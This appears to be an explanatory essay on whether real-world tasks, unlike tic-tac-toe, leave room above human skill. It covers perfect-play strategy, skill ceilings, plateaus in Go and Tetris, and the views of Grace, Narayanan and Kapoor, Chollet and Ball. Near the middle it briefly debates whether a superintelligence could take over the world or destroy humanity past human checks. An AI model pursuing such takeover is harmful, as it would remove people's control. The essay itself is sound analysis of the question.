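# The tic-tac-toe analogy: do real-world tasks leave room for more than human skill?

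## Tic-tac-toe, skill ceilings and headroom

The tic-tac-toe analogy is used to argue that greater intelligence would add little to some tasks. Nobody, however intelligent, can beat a careful player at tic-tac-toe (noughts and crosses in Britain), because the careful player can always force a draw. Some skeptics about superhuman AI, notably those who regard AI as a "normal technology", think much practical work is similar because skilled people already do it nearly as well as possible, so a far more intelligent machine would add little. Their critics think tic-tac-toe is the exception. The two sides disagree about headroom, the gap between the best that people do and the best that is possible. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, an essay on the argument that AI threatens human existence, Katja Grace (2022) calls the amount of headroom an open question but guesses that it is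 large.

### The game and its perfect strategy

Two players take turns marking the squares of a three-by-three grid with X or O. X moves first, and the first player to fill a row, column or diagonal wins. Nine squares with three states each give 3⁹ = 19,683 configurations, but many of these cannot arise in play (five Xs and no Os, for instance). The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) counts 5,478 legal positions, or 765 if rotations and mirror images count as the same position. There are more possible games than positions, since players can reach the same position by many routes. Jesper Juul, who studies games, listed all 255,168 games: X wins 131,184, O wins 77,904, and 46,080 are draws. Although only 18% of the listed games are draws, two careful players always draw.

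Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that in any finite two-player game with no hidden information, no chance, and one side's gain equal to the other's loss, either one of the players has a strategy that always wins, or each has a strategy that never loses. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (Garrido Merchán, 2026) restates the theorem. Backward induction determines which case applies. It gives every finished board a value of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss, from the perspective of the player whose turn it would be. It then works backwards, giving each earlier position the value of the best move available from it. The empty tic-tac-toe board has a value of 0, a draw. Perfect play means a strategy that secures the best result the game allows against any opponent, and a player achieves it by never making a move that lowers the value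 of the position.

Game theorists distinguish how much they know about such a game. It is ultra-weakly solved if they know the value of the opening position, weakly solved if they also know a strategy that achieves this value from the start, and strongly solved if they know a best move in every legal position. Tic-tac-toe is strongly solved. Zermelo's reasoning extends to chess, so chess has a best possible result too, though nobody has proved what it is. What sets tic-tac-toe apart is that an ordinary person can learn the whole strategy. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, used this list in a program of 1972. On each turn the player makes the first move that applies:

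1. Win: complete a line that already holds two of your marks.
2. Block: if the opponent has two in a line, take the remaining square.
3. Fork: make a move that creates two threats at once, since the opponent can block only one.
4. Block a fork: if the opponent has just one square from which to fork, take it. If there are several, make two in a line to force the opponent to block, provided that the forced block does not itself create a fork.
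5. Take the centre.
6. Take the corner opposite one that the opponent holds.
7. Take any empty corner.
8. Take any empty side square.

A player who follows the list never loses. Number the squares 1 to 9 from left to right and top to bottom, and suppose X is as skilled as you like. X opens in corner 1, O takes the centre (5), and X sets a trap by taking the opposite corner (9). X can now fork from either remaining corner, and if O takes one of them, X must block in the other, which makes the fork. O follows Rule 4 and plays side square 2 instead, which threatens to complete the middle column. X blocks at 8 and now has two in the bottom row, so O blocks at 7. That threatens the diagonal, so X blocks at 3, O blocks the right-hand column at 6, and X fills the last square, 4. The game is a draw. After O's second move, every move was a forced block, so more foresight could not have given X a better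 option.

The fourth rule needs particular care. *Tic-Tac-Toe Strategy* (Rapaport, 2002) reproduces a shorter list of rules for the first player from the *Encyclopedia of Computer Science*, in which the player just takes the square from which the opponent could fork. A second player who followed that rule would fall into the trap above.

Garrido Merchán's own experiment gives some idea of how little there is to know about tic-tac-toe. A language model set every weight of a neural network that plays the game by reasoning from the rules, without training data. The network never loses. A fixed set of tactical conditions handles nearly all of the 4,520 positions in which a player has a move to make, and a table of 80 exceptions covers the rest. In two chess endgames, the only exact network found with the same approach was a table with one entry for every position.

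Children learn the steps on the list in order. According to the University of Northern Iowa's *Tic-Tac-Toe*, a page for teachers, they can play a version of the game from about age three, though at that age they often think that both players can win. 張 (2022), *玩井字棋遊戲與幼兒執行功能之相關*, a Taiwanese study of tic-tac-toe and kindergartners' mental control, reviews research on the later steps. The psychologists Kevin Crowley and Robert Siegler found in 1993 that most kindergartners knew how to win and about half knew how to block. All the third graders (eight or nine years old) did both, and most could fork. Blocking a fork came last. In interviews that Rheta DeVries and David Fernie published in 1990, children began to plan forks at about seven and switched flexibly between forking and blocking from about eleven. Children seem to recognize good strategies before they use them. Siegler and Crowley's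 *Constraints on Learning in Nonprivileged Domains* found that nine-year-olds who did not yet fork judged forking smarter than their own strategy. Many children can therefore learn to play perfectly by about ten or eleven, and no adult can play better than that.

### Task, ceiling and headroom

In this debate, a *task* is a piece of work with a fixed description and a way to score how well someone did it. For tic-tac-toe, the description is the rules, and a natural score is one point for a win, half a point for a draw and nothing for a loss, averaged over many games against a careful opponent.

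The *skill ceiling* is the best score any agent could reach under the task's rules. In tic-tac-toe it is 0.5, because a careful opponent never loses. *Headroom* is the ceiling minus the best human performance. Many people score 0.5, so the headroom is zero. A task is *saturated* when performance has reached or nearly reached the ceiling, as human performance has in tic-tac-toe.

Tic-tac-toe's skill ceiling depends on its rules. Grace, who also uses tic-tac-toe as the standard case, limits the claim to machines "playing within the rules". A player who distracts the opponent and alters a mark may well win more often, but is no longer doing the same task. Changing the rules can also move the ceiling. On a three-by-three-by-three cube, the first player wins easily by opening in the centre.

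Every finite game of the kind Zermelo studied has a skill ceiling, so having one doesn't mean that a task leaves either a little or a lot of room above human skill. To show that a job resembles tic-tac-toe, a skeptic has to show that people already do it nearly as well as possible.

### Why headroom can be small

Grace sorts tasks with little headroom into three kinds. In the first, people know what the best performance looks like and can get close to it. In the second, people already capture most of the task's value. In the third, further improvement soon becomes intractable.

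Tic-tac-toe is a task where people know the best possible performance and reach it. Grace's other examples are solving a Rubik's cube reliably and extracting calories from fuel. The case for a skill ceiling is strongest for tasks like these, because we can compare what people do with the best possible result.

The fork is an example of captured value. Grace suggests that most of a fork's usefulness comes from having a handle with prongs on the end. Designers still improve forks a little, and a machine might make these improvements more than twice as fast. But if forks are already 95% as good as they can be, the best possible fork is worth only about 5% more than the present one (1 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 1.05), and no amount of intelligence can double its value. Grace chose the 95% as an illustration, and nobody has measured the figure for most products. Measuring it requires knowing how good the ideal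 version would be, which is much harder to judge for a fork than for tic-tac-toe.

Intractable tasks have small headroom for the opposite reason to tic-tac-toe. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, a post for the research group AI Impacts, draw the line clearly: a task can be so easy that people do it almost perfectly, or so hard that even a superintelligence could not do it well. Their main example of a hard task with a low ceiling is predicting a chaotic system, one in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. If the error in today's measurements is *e*₀, the error after a time *t* is roughly *e*₀ · exp(*λt*), where *λ* is the rate of growth. A forecast stays useful until the error reaches some tolerable limit *E*, which happens at

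*T* = (1/*λ*) · ln(*E*/*e*₀).

Forecast length grows only logarithmically with measurement precision. If errors double every two days, measuring everything ten times more precisely extends the forecast by less than a week, and another tenfold improvement adds the same again. Heninger and Johnson put the useful range of detailed weather simulations at about ten days, after which the simulations do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate. People can reduce the uncertainty that comes from instruments and algorithms, but no one can remove the part that comes from thermal noise and quantum effects.

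A low skill ceiling on one question does not imply a low ceiling on related questions. Heninger and Johnson point out that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact course is not. They add that a superintelligence might find patterns in those statistics that people have missed. Hard tasks can also have high ceilings. Proving theorems is hard, and people are nowhere near the limit of what can be proved.

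Chance can also lower a game's skill ceiling. The extreme case is Candy Land, a children's board game in which players draw cards, move as the cards direct and never make a choice. Over many two-player games with the first turn shared equally, every player wins half the time. Perfect tic-tac-toe players also score half against each other, counting a draw as half a win. But a careful adult will beat a four-year-old at tic-tac-toe, while the two are equals at Candy Land because skill has no effect. The newsletter AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* uses Candy Land to argue that a machine's failure to beat people at a game without skill is no evidence of what it could do elsewhere.

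Most real tasks mix skill with chance. Forecasters use the term *irreducible error* for the error that remains even for the best possible predictor, because the outcome depends partly on chance or on facts that nobody can obtain. For example, the best possible forecast for a fair coin is a 50% chance of heads, which still leaves the result of the next toss unknown.

What a more capable agent can gain depends on why the headroom is small. It can only match people at tasks they have mastered. It can improve an object like the fork, but the improvements matter little. Where chaos limits performance, it may gain more from better instruments than from better thinking, and where chance alone determines the outcome, it gains nothing.

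### The same game with a different score

A skill ceiling depends on how the task is scored, so a new score can create headroom in a game that seemed to have none. A perfect tic-tac-toe player cannot win more often against a careful opponent, but can play faster, more cheaply, and on a million boards at once. Someone who takes a minute per game would need nearly two years without sleep to play a million games, while a computer could play them in very little time, with no better moves. People who play perfectly have no headroom if the score is the average result, but they are far below the ceiling if it is the number of perfect games per hour or per dollar. The Rubik's cube is similar, because machines cannot be much more reliable than the best human solvers but are far quicker.

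The rule list above opens in the centre and guarantees a draw, but it doesn't guarantee the most wins against beginners. A corner opening leaves the second player only one safe reply out of eight, the centre, while a centre opening leaves four. The corner therefore makes the first reply harder, but players also go wrong later, and analysts disagree about which opening wins more often against people who make mistakes. If the game is scored by wins against imperfect opponents, a player who studied the mistakes beginners make could do better than one who followed the list, but would have no advantage against a careful opponent. Grace counts contests in general among the tasks likely to have a lot of headroom, for reasons that have more to do with the opponent than the board.

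A skeptic can fairly object that superhuman skill should be judged by the quality of the result, not by speed, and that working faster doesn't improve the result when humans already do a task as well as possible. Whether this objection successfully defends the analogy depends on what the person who wants the work done cares about. Under Grace's test, speed creates headroom if doing the task twice as fast is twice as good and thinking time sets the pace. Arithmetic met both conditions before the calculator. Grace expects medical research to mostly fail the second, because much of the delay comes from things other than thinking.

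## The argument that most practical tasks leave little room

The skeptical argument starts from a fact about tasks and ends with a claim about intelligence:

1. Tasks have skill ceilings.
2. On most tasks of practical value, skilled people are already near the ceiling.
3. How well an agent does such tasks determines what it can achieve in the world.
4. So intelligence beyond the human level adds little.

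Several writers defend parts of this argument, but none defends all of it. They are mostly answering what Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, calls the "superintelligence perspective". On that view, AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, which will quickly lead to systems that are far more capable than any person at virtually every cognitive task and that transform the world soon afterward. A skeptic can accept that machines will build more intelligent machines and still deny that the extra intelligence would be worth much.

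Grace guesses that there is a lot of headroom, but describes what the world would look like if there were little. Schemes slightly more complicated than today's would work, but the world's uncertainties would defeat anything much more complicated. Better commercial decisions would add some value everywhere, but most products would already be close to their potential. Science would have a brief golden age, until the newly easy discoveries ran out.

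Even if people are near the ceiling on most tasks, it does not follow that greater intelligence would add little. Suppose an economy consists of 100 tasks, each worth one unit at today's level of human performance. People have reached the ceiling on 90 of them, and a machine could do the other ten tasks ten times as well. If the values add up, the total rises from 100 to 190. But if the 100 tasks are steps in a single process, each takes an hour, and the machine does ten of them ten times as fast, the total time falls only from 100 hours to 91. A skeptic therefore also has to show either that the remaining tasks have little room for improvement, or that the tasks at the ceiling limit the gains from improving the others.

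### Chance and missing knowledge

The best-known version comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet did, and to take decades to have its full effect. They think the important thing is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and that people get it more from technology than from intelligence. Modern people are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate.

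Narayanan and Kapoor think AI can leave people far behind at relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. Chess is one, because it rewards fast calculation. The post *superhuman isn't well specified* puts the best human chess player's rating at 2837 and the best programs' at about 3700. The Elo system turns a difference in ratings into an expected score, and a gap of 863 points gives the weaker player

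1 / (1 + 10^(863/400)) ≈ 0.007,

or less than one point in a hundred games, if human and computer ratings are comparable. Most work, Narayanan and Kapoor argue, needs neither high-speed calculation nor fast reactions. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast part and keep control of the whole.

In many other areas, such as forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interests, they expect a high irreducible error, with human performance "essentially near that limit". This is step 2 of the argument, and it doesn't require the tasks to be easy. Forecasting an election is hard, and a forecaster close to the skill ceiling can still be wrong often. Candy Land, where chance decides everything, is a better comparison here than tic-tac-toe.

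A high irreducible error doesn't show that people are near the limit. A forecaster's total error has an irreducible part and a part that a better forecaster could remove. If 60% of the error is irreducible, the best possible forecaster would still cut the total by 40%. Showing that chance plays a large role therefore doesn't establish that the removable part is small. To support their claim, Narayanan and Kapoor have to measure how much error skilled people could still avoid.

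In a World Bank slide deck titled *AI as Normal Technology*, like his essay with Kapoor, Narayanan separates three limits on human ability: computational limits (chess), intrinsic limits (writing) and knowledge limits (medical research). He adds that "most tasks aren't like chess". Computational limits concern how much people can work out and how quickly, so a machine can overcome them. Intrinsic limits presumably lie in the task itself, so no agent can overcome them. Knowledge limits concern facts that nobody has yet. The essay suggests that intelligence alone would not remove these, because new scientific and social knowledge will probably require experiments on people or organizations, from drug tests to economic policy, and societies will not and should not let such experiments expand rapidly.

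These limits affect the skill ceiling differently. A knowledge limit can leave little room for improvement now but more later. Medical researchers may already do nearly as well as the existing data allow, though they are still far from curing most diseases, and each new trial raises the best result anyone could reach. An intrinsic limit is permanent, but whether writing has one is debatable. A better writer may be unable to improve a short email about a meeting, but it is much harder to say how good a novel could be.

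Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI with people who use AI, and see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than such people. This comparison can't show that unaided human skill is near the best possible. Someone who copies a chess program's moves plays as well as the program, so their claim holds even in chess, where unaided people play far worse than programs. Grace makes a similar point about art. An AI agent that made pictures would be much faster than a person working in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one working in late 2022, who had AI art tools. The comparison does bear on whether people can stay in control of AI, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's main concern.

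### A limit on intelligence itself

François Chollet, an AI researcher who specializes in measuring AI's abilities, makes a more general claim. In a March 2026 post, he compared increasing intelligence to "making the ball rounder" and rejected the comparison with making a tower taller. A ball's roundness has a limit, unlike a tower's height. Engineers measure roundness by sphericity, the surface area of a sphere divided by that of an object with the same volume. A cube scores about 0.81 and a perfect sphere scores 1. Once a ball reaches 0.99, polishing can add at most 0.01.

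Chollet describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, a critical reply to the 2026 post, explains this ratio as how efficiently a system turns experience into models that work in new situations. In this sense, an intelligent system needs few examples to learn something new. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) had already called for a definition that would allow comparisons between AI systems, and between those systems and people.

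Such a bound would limit a system's conversion ratio, *r*, but not its amount of experience, *D*. In a simplified model, the system learns *K* = *rD*. If people already reach 90% of the highest possible *r*, greater intelligence can raise *K* by at most a factor of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, from the same experience. But a machine with a thousand times as much experience would learn a thousand times as much at the same ratio. Chollet grants that smart people have not quite reached the bound, and that machines will have other advantages, such as greater speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. He argues that people can get most of those advantages from external tools.

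Chollet therefore relies on a claim about learning in general, and doesn't need to claim that people are near the ceiling on particular tasks. If the general claim is true, greater intelligence, in his narrow sense, would add little to any task. It is hard to show that people are near the bound. Towell, who partly agrees with Chollet, cites people's scores of about 85% on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles that Chollet designed, and their lead over the AI systems of the time. But a lead over machines doesn't show how close people are to the best possible learner.

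Towell's first objection is the "no free lunch" theorem, that no algorithm is best at every possible problem. Evolution fitted human minds to a particular range of problems, so they may be close to optimal there and poor elsewhere. The theorem alone doesn't refute Chollet, since the problems people care about are a tiny part of all possible problems and may suit human minds. But it does mean that "near-optimal" is meaningful only for a specified set of problems.

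Towell's other main objection is that a notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner can still consider only about seven at a time and will miss any pattern that shows up only when all 500 are considered together. Towell's example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, a problem that people worked on for decades with supercomputers and did not solve. If Chollet's external tools include AI, then people can match AI by using it, and the claim is nearly empty. If they include only notebooks and ordinary software, AlphaFold is a counterexample. Grace adds that people seem to reuse mental machinery built for other purposes, which is a reason to doubt that the human mind is well suited even to its everyday subjects. Grace reports mostly using intuitions about water to think about macroeconomics.

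Noah Smith, an economics blogger, limits the claim to a few kinds of thinking. He suggested in 2025 and again in 2026 that people may be near the theoretical maximum at finding patterns in sparse data, combining them into judgement and putting them into words. On this view, AI will surpass Terence Tao, one of the greatest living mathematicians, at mathematics, but it may never be much better than a thoughtful person at deciding where to have lunch. His evidence is that chatbots had improved greatly at mathematics, coding and forecasting without seeming much more intelligent in conversation. He also notes that Tao would sound like a fairly smart, normal person when talking about lunch.

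Both observations have other explanations. Conversation has no agreed score, so a user who notices no improvement may have reached the limit of their own ability to judge. Tao's views on lunch show that mathematical talent doesn't carry over to restaurants, but someone or something else could still be far better at choosing them. A good choice also depends on knowing the other person's tastes and the local restaurants, so a friend who knows both can choose better than a cleverer stranger. The difference between a good lunch and the best possible one may also be too small to matter, as with Grace's fork.

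Smith gives a more general reason for expecting a ceiling. If intelligence is the ability to extract information from data, even an infinitely powerful mind can extract only what the data contain. Information theory has a theorem to this effect, the data-processing inequality. Let *X* be the fact you want to know, *Y* the data you have about it, and *Z* any conclusion you compute from *Y* alone. Then

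*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*),

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. No amount of clever processing can tell you more about *X* than the data already do. This is strong support for the claim that tasks have skill ceilings, provided the data stay fixed. It doesn't show how much of the available information people already extract, and in genetics or astronomy, for example, they extracted very little before they had computers.

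In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) questions whether the debate about runaway self-improvement is the right one to have about AI safety. He suggests that most practical tasks may leave little room for more than human skill, but he doesn't conclude that AI will matter little. He expects that it could bring very large gains in productivity without being much more intelligent than people.

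A looser version of the argument appeals to diminishing returns. In a newspaper column, *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, Mukunda (2026) argues that the more you know, the harder it is to learn more. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman also appeal to diminishing returns in long-term planning. Yet diminishing returns don't imply a ceiling. As *x* increases, both log *x* and 1 − 1/*x* grow ever more slowly, but log *x* passes any limit you choose, while 1 − 1/*x* never reaches 1. To conclude that more intelligence adds little, a skeptic also has to show that the next gains are too small or too expensive to matter.

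### Limits outside the thinker

In his 2026 essay *2023*, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump White House, argues that intelligence has limits without claiming that people are near them. Like Smith, he defines intelligence as the ability to extract patterns from data, but he sees "no law of physics that says human sample efficiency is nature's limit". He expects people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, probably within a decade. He disagrees with Chollet almost completely on this point.

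Ball doubts that such machines could do anything they liked, because he thinks most interesting facts about the world don't follow from first principles. He imagines a dry planet with mountains that is about to gain an atmosphere and rain. Ball thinks a superintelligence couldn't predict from a map exactly where every river, lake and ocean will be in 50 years, because no computation would reach the answer faster than the planet itself. The scientist Stephen Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility. The example is persuasive only about exact answers. Weather simulations give useful forecasts, though only days ahead. Ball deliberately sets aside the easier question of predicting a rough map of the future rivers, which could also be very valuable.

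People usually improve their understanding of complex systems through experiments or new businesses, which take time and money however intelligent the experimenter is. Much knowledge is also hard to obtain. Ball's example is the chipmaker TSMC, where some knowledge is secret and some is spread across the company, so no single employee has all of it. He also does not believe that a child with an IQ of 1,000, raised by Aristotle in ancient Greece, would invent modern science within a few decades.

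Ball concludes from these points that a superintelligence would fail to take over the world, because the attempt would require capital, hidden knowledge, success with hard-to-predict systems and a way past many human checks. He still calls intelligence "tremendously useful" and thinks AI will probably matter more than most earlier general-purpose technologies.

*what if superintelligence is just weak*, a reply to Ball, objects that an AI would only need to be better than people, not all-powerful, to destroy humanity. The objection has some force, because people also lack time, money and hidden knowledge. If both sides face the same obstacles, the more intelligent side could still get past them more often. Ball's case is stronger where people already have what the machine lacks, such as factories, legal authority or unwritten know-how.

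Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on limits of this kind, and more heavily than on the claim about irreducible error. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they summarize their thesis as the claim that a long chain of causes lies between what AI can do and what happens in society. Benefits and harms come when people deploy a system, and many limits on the system's power lie outside it, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. This thesis doesn't include the claim that people are near the ceiling on most tasks. If AI turned out to be far better than people at forecasting, one of their predictions would fail, but their main thesis would survive.

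Their thesis also conflicts with step 3, the claim that task performance determines what an agent can achieve. In a note about AI automating its own development, Narayanan predicts that automating every task in most cognitive jobs wouldn't cause a sudden break, because people would still do the essential but hard-to-specify work between the tasks. Narayanan (2026) adds in a conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that the framework holds "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, for example through AI that improves itself.

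Dropping step 3 helps the skeptic because a machine could then excel at every task and still change little. But it also weakens the skeptic's case, because even if people were at the ceiling on every task, a more intelligent agent could still achieve more by finding a different way to reach the same end.

### What one saturated game can prove

None of these writers claims that most tasks are as simple as tic-tac-toe. Narayanan and Kapoor blame chance and missing knowledge, Ball blames the difficulty of complex systems, and Chollet's claim is about learning. Smith's lunch example comes closest, but it illustrates one kind of thinking, and he exempts mathematics and coding. The literal claim would be easy to refute, since nobody can write down eight rules that guarantee a surgeon or a shopkeeper the best possible result.

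An analogy with tic-tac-toe supports a conclusion about another task only if the two share whatever produces the result in tic-tac-toe. People reach the ceiling in tic-tac-toe because the game has few positions, hides no information, and has a perfect strategy that a child can learn. A skeptic who says that diagnosing illness is similar must show either that diagnosis shares these features or that something else, such as chance, puts the ceiling equally close to what doctors already achieve.

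Tic-tac-toe shows that skill ceilings exist and that people can reach them, so more intelligence doesn't always produce better results. But one example can't show that people are near the ceiling on most valuable tasks, especially when people chose it for being unusually simple. A ten-year-old can match any machine at tic-tac-toe. Chess has a ceiling too, but the best human would score less than one point in a hundred games against the best chess programs. To defend step 2, a skeptic needs to estimate the best possible performance without assuming that the best human performance is close to it.

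## Telling a ceiling from a plateau

The simplest evidence for step 2, the claim that skilled people are near the ceiling on most valuable tasks, is that people have stopped getting better at them. A *plateau* is a period in which performance stops improving, whether or not it has reached the ceiling. Reaching a ceiling causes a plateau, but so can other things, such as everyone learning from the same teachers or using the same equipment. Suppose performance always levels off at the ceiling, and also levels off for decades on half of the tasks with plenty of headroom. Then learning that a task has plateaued only doubles the odds that people have reached its ceiling. Professional Go and the video game Tetris both had long plateaus that ended, for different reasons.

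### Sixty-six flat years in Go

In Go, two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to enclose more of it than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion. To see what happened to human play afterwards, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analyzed 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. For each one they had KataGo, a program stronger than any person, pick its own move in the same position and estimate the chance of winning after either choice. The quality of the human move is

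*Q* = 100 − (*w*_AI − *w*_human),

where *w* is the estimated chance of winning, in percent. If KataGo's move wins 55% of the time and the professional's wins 52%, the professional scores 97.

After adjusting for differences between players, they found that move quality barely changed from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply. Most moves improved by about 0.6 percentage points of winning chance. The first move that made a game differ from every earlier game on record improved by about 1.1 points. A professional plays 30 of the first 60 moves, so if gains of 0.6 add up, they come to about 18 points against an opponent who has not improved.

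Memorizing the program's moves could explain some of this improvement, but not all of it. About 40% of the human moves matched KataGo's choice, and when Shin and colleagues removed these, the remaining moves still showed improvement. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, even though by move 21, 99% of games no longer match any earlier recorded game.

The timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused the change. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of AI's effect on elite players, describes a natural experiment that gives better evidence. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The review also covers a study by Choi and colleagues, who found that after a free program came out in early 2017, quality rose by about two points in less than two years and then levelled off again.

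That second plateau is no better evidence of a ceiling than the one before it. Ke Jie, then the world's top player, lost 3–0 to a version of AlphaGo in 2017 and concluded that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* (Gobet and Sala, 2019) recounts that a newer version beat the one Ke had played 89–11 a few months later. KataGo isn't perfect either, so *Q* measures distance from a very strong player and may understate the distance from the ceiling.

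Go players may have been stuck for so long partly because they learned from one another. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes a reply that was popular in the late 1980s and early 1990s and had a respectable win rate. In 1996 the great player Go Seigen called it poor, and it soon vanished from professional play. When everyone drops a move because an expert criticized it, nobody finds out whether the expert was wrong. Players probably still made some slow progress. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that human players' moves matched those of a modern program more and more often over 300 years, with a steep increase after 2017.

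### Tetris after level 29

In Tetris, players steer falling blocks into complete rows, which then disappear. In the 1989 version for the Nintendo Entertainment System, the blocks reach their top speed at level 29. Players who hold down the directional pad, as most did, can no longer move a block to the side before it lands, and the blocks soon fill the screen. Tetris Interest's *Blue Scuti Became The First Person To Beat NES Tetris* explains that players called level 29 the "killscreen" and that the developers never tested what came after it.

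Thor Aackerlund reached level 30 of Tetris in 2011 by "hypertapping", or pressing the pad many times in quick succession, according to Galaxus. From 2020, players used a faster technique called rolling, in which they drum their fingers on the back of the controller to push the pad against their thumb. In December 2023, 13-year-old Willis Gibson used rolling to reach level 157 and a record score of over 6.8 million before the game crashed. His game lasted about 38 minutes, and only an AI had crashed Tetris before, according to 404 Media's *13-Year-Old Becomes First Person to Ever Beat Tetris*.

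Players had mistaken the ceiling for holding down the pad for the ceiling of the game. The rules of Tetris don't specify how to press the buttons, and the blocks fell at the same speed in 2023 as in 1989. Players looking for the real end of the game did better by studying the game itself. Tetris Interest's *The Rolling Revolution* describes how, in 2022, they worked out which events at which levels would crash it, more than a year before anyone got that far. Even the crash may not be the ceiling, because it depends on details such as how many rows the player clears at once, and a player who knows these details can try to avoid it.

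### Why stop at the human level?

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, the AI Futures Project makes a general argument of this kind. The group, which expects AI to begin rapidly improving itself within two to ten years, accepts that some tasks have an irreducible error but sees "no reason to place this at the human level". It doubts that there is a single human level, since the best person in a village of 100 will usually lose to the best in a city of a million, who will lose to the best in the world. People repeatedly hail someone as the limit of human talent, and then someone else does better.

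Tools raise the best performance further. The writers give the example of baseball, where Mark McGwire with steroids outperformed Ty Cobb without them, regardless of who had more talent. Forecasters have likewise improved through better selection, teamwork and software. Finally, evolution shaped human abilities on the African savanna, where nobody gained anything from making the best possible forecasts, so it would be a strange coincidence if people made them. The writers compare treating the current champion as the limit to seeing that the fastest runner reaches 25 miles per hour and concluding that this is the speed of light.

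This is a good argument that the best performance so far is rarely the best possible. But Narayanan and Kapoor say only that people are *near* the limit, and a history of broken records can't refute that. If results come independently from the same continuous distribution, the chance that the *n*th is a new record is 1/*n*, whether or not the distribution has an upper limit. People can therefore keep breaking records forever while already close to a limit.

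The size of the improvements matters more. If skill follows a bell curve, which has no upper limit, the best of 100 people will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, the best of a million about 4.9, and the best of 8 billion about 6.4. If scores are instead spread evenly between 0 and 100, the best of 100 people will score about 99 and the best of a million about 99.9999. The second score is still higher, but both are within about 1% of the ceiling.

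Shrinking improvements can point to a limit. If each new record adds half as much as the one before, all future records together will add only as much as the latest one did. This estimate is reliable only while the pattern holds, and anyone who had extrapolated professional Go in 2015 would have predicted almost no improvement. In chess, Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* quotes a 1990 paper by Hans Berliner and colleagues, who had found diminishing returns from making programs search further ahead. They concluded that without more chess knowledge, deeper search would not produce a world-class player in the foreseeable future. A rival team predicted that deeper search would take their own machine to a rating of 3400. In 1997 that team's machine, Deep Blue, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, at a strength that Regan places between the two predictions.

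Some tasks are saturated, so better tools no longer help. In correspondence chess, players have days to think and may consult chess programs. According to *ELO rating*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, the world championship that started in 2022 had produced 126 draws and no wins. These players are probably not perfect, but they make too few mistakes for equally well-equipped opponents to beat them.

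The coincidence argument also has exceptions, because people design many tasks for other people to complete. A 20-word spelling test has a ceiling of 20, which many children reach, so it is no surprise that the limit falls at the human level. The argument is much stronger for tasks that nobody designed with human abilities in mind, such as predicting a war or finding a drug, where the ceiling depends on the world and has no particular connection to what people can do. Even then, the argument doesn't establish how far the ceiling is above human performance. Measuring that distance requires finding the ceiling without relying on human results.

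### Finding a ceiling without reaching it

A full solution to a game gives the exact ceiling, so people can be compared directly with perfect play. Researchers have proved that checkers on the standard board is a draw, and they have solved every chess position with up to seven pieces. Regan describes an early case, the chess ending with king and queen against king and rook. Experts thought they understood this ending and believed that the defender had to keep the rook near the king. Ken Thompson, a computer scientist, compiled a table of perfect play and found that the rook could often roam the board, delaying its capture for up to 31 moves. In 1978 he challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne to beat the table within the 50 moves that the rules allow. Browne failed, studied the ending extensively, and tried again. This time he captured the rook on move 50, at least 19 moves later than he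 would have with perfect play.

Full solutions are expensive. The seven-piece tables take up 140 terabytes, and a chess game starts with 32 pieces.

A theoretical bound is a proof that nobody can do better than some score, though it needn't show how to reach that score. It is hard to find a bound tight enough to be useful. For example, a chess player who chooses at random among about 35 legal moves in a 40-move game has at least a (1/35)^40 chance, about 1 in 10^62, of playing perfectly. If chess is a draw with best play, as nearly everyone believes, the Elo formula then implies that a perfect player's rating is at most about 25,000 points above the random player's. The best programs are rated about 3700, so this bound is too loose to be of much use.

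Regan sketches a tighter bound that depends on an assumption. Suppose today's best programs could draw a fraction *d* of their games against any opponent, even a perfect one. The opponent's average score is then at most 1 − *d*/2, and its rating advantage at most

400 · log₁₀((2 − *d*)/*d*).

The ceiling would be at most 191 points above the programs if they could draw half their games against a perfect player, and at most 511 points above them if they could draw one in ten. Nobody knows the draw rate *d*, because there is no perfect player to test them against, but Regan suspects that the ceiling is close in chess and further off in Go.

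A third method is to handicap the stronger player, increasing the disadvantage until the two sides score equally. The final handicap measures the stronger player's lead in the game's own units, whereas a rating depends only on who wins. As Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* points out, if people were 99% of the way to perfect chess and programs 99.9%, the programs might still win every time.

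### How many pawns ahead?

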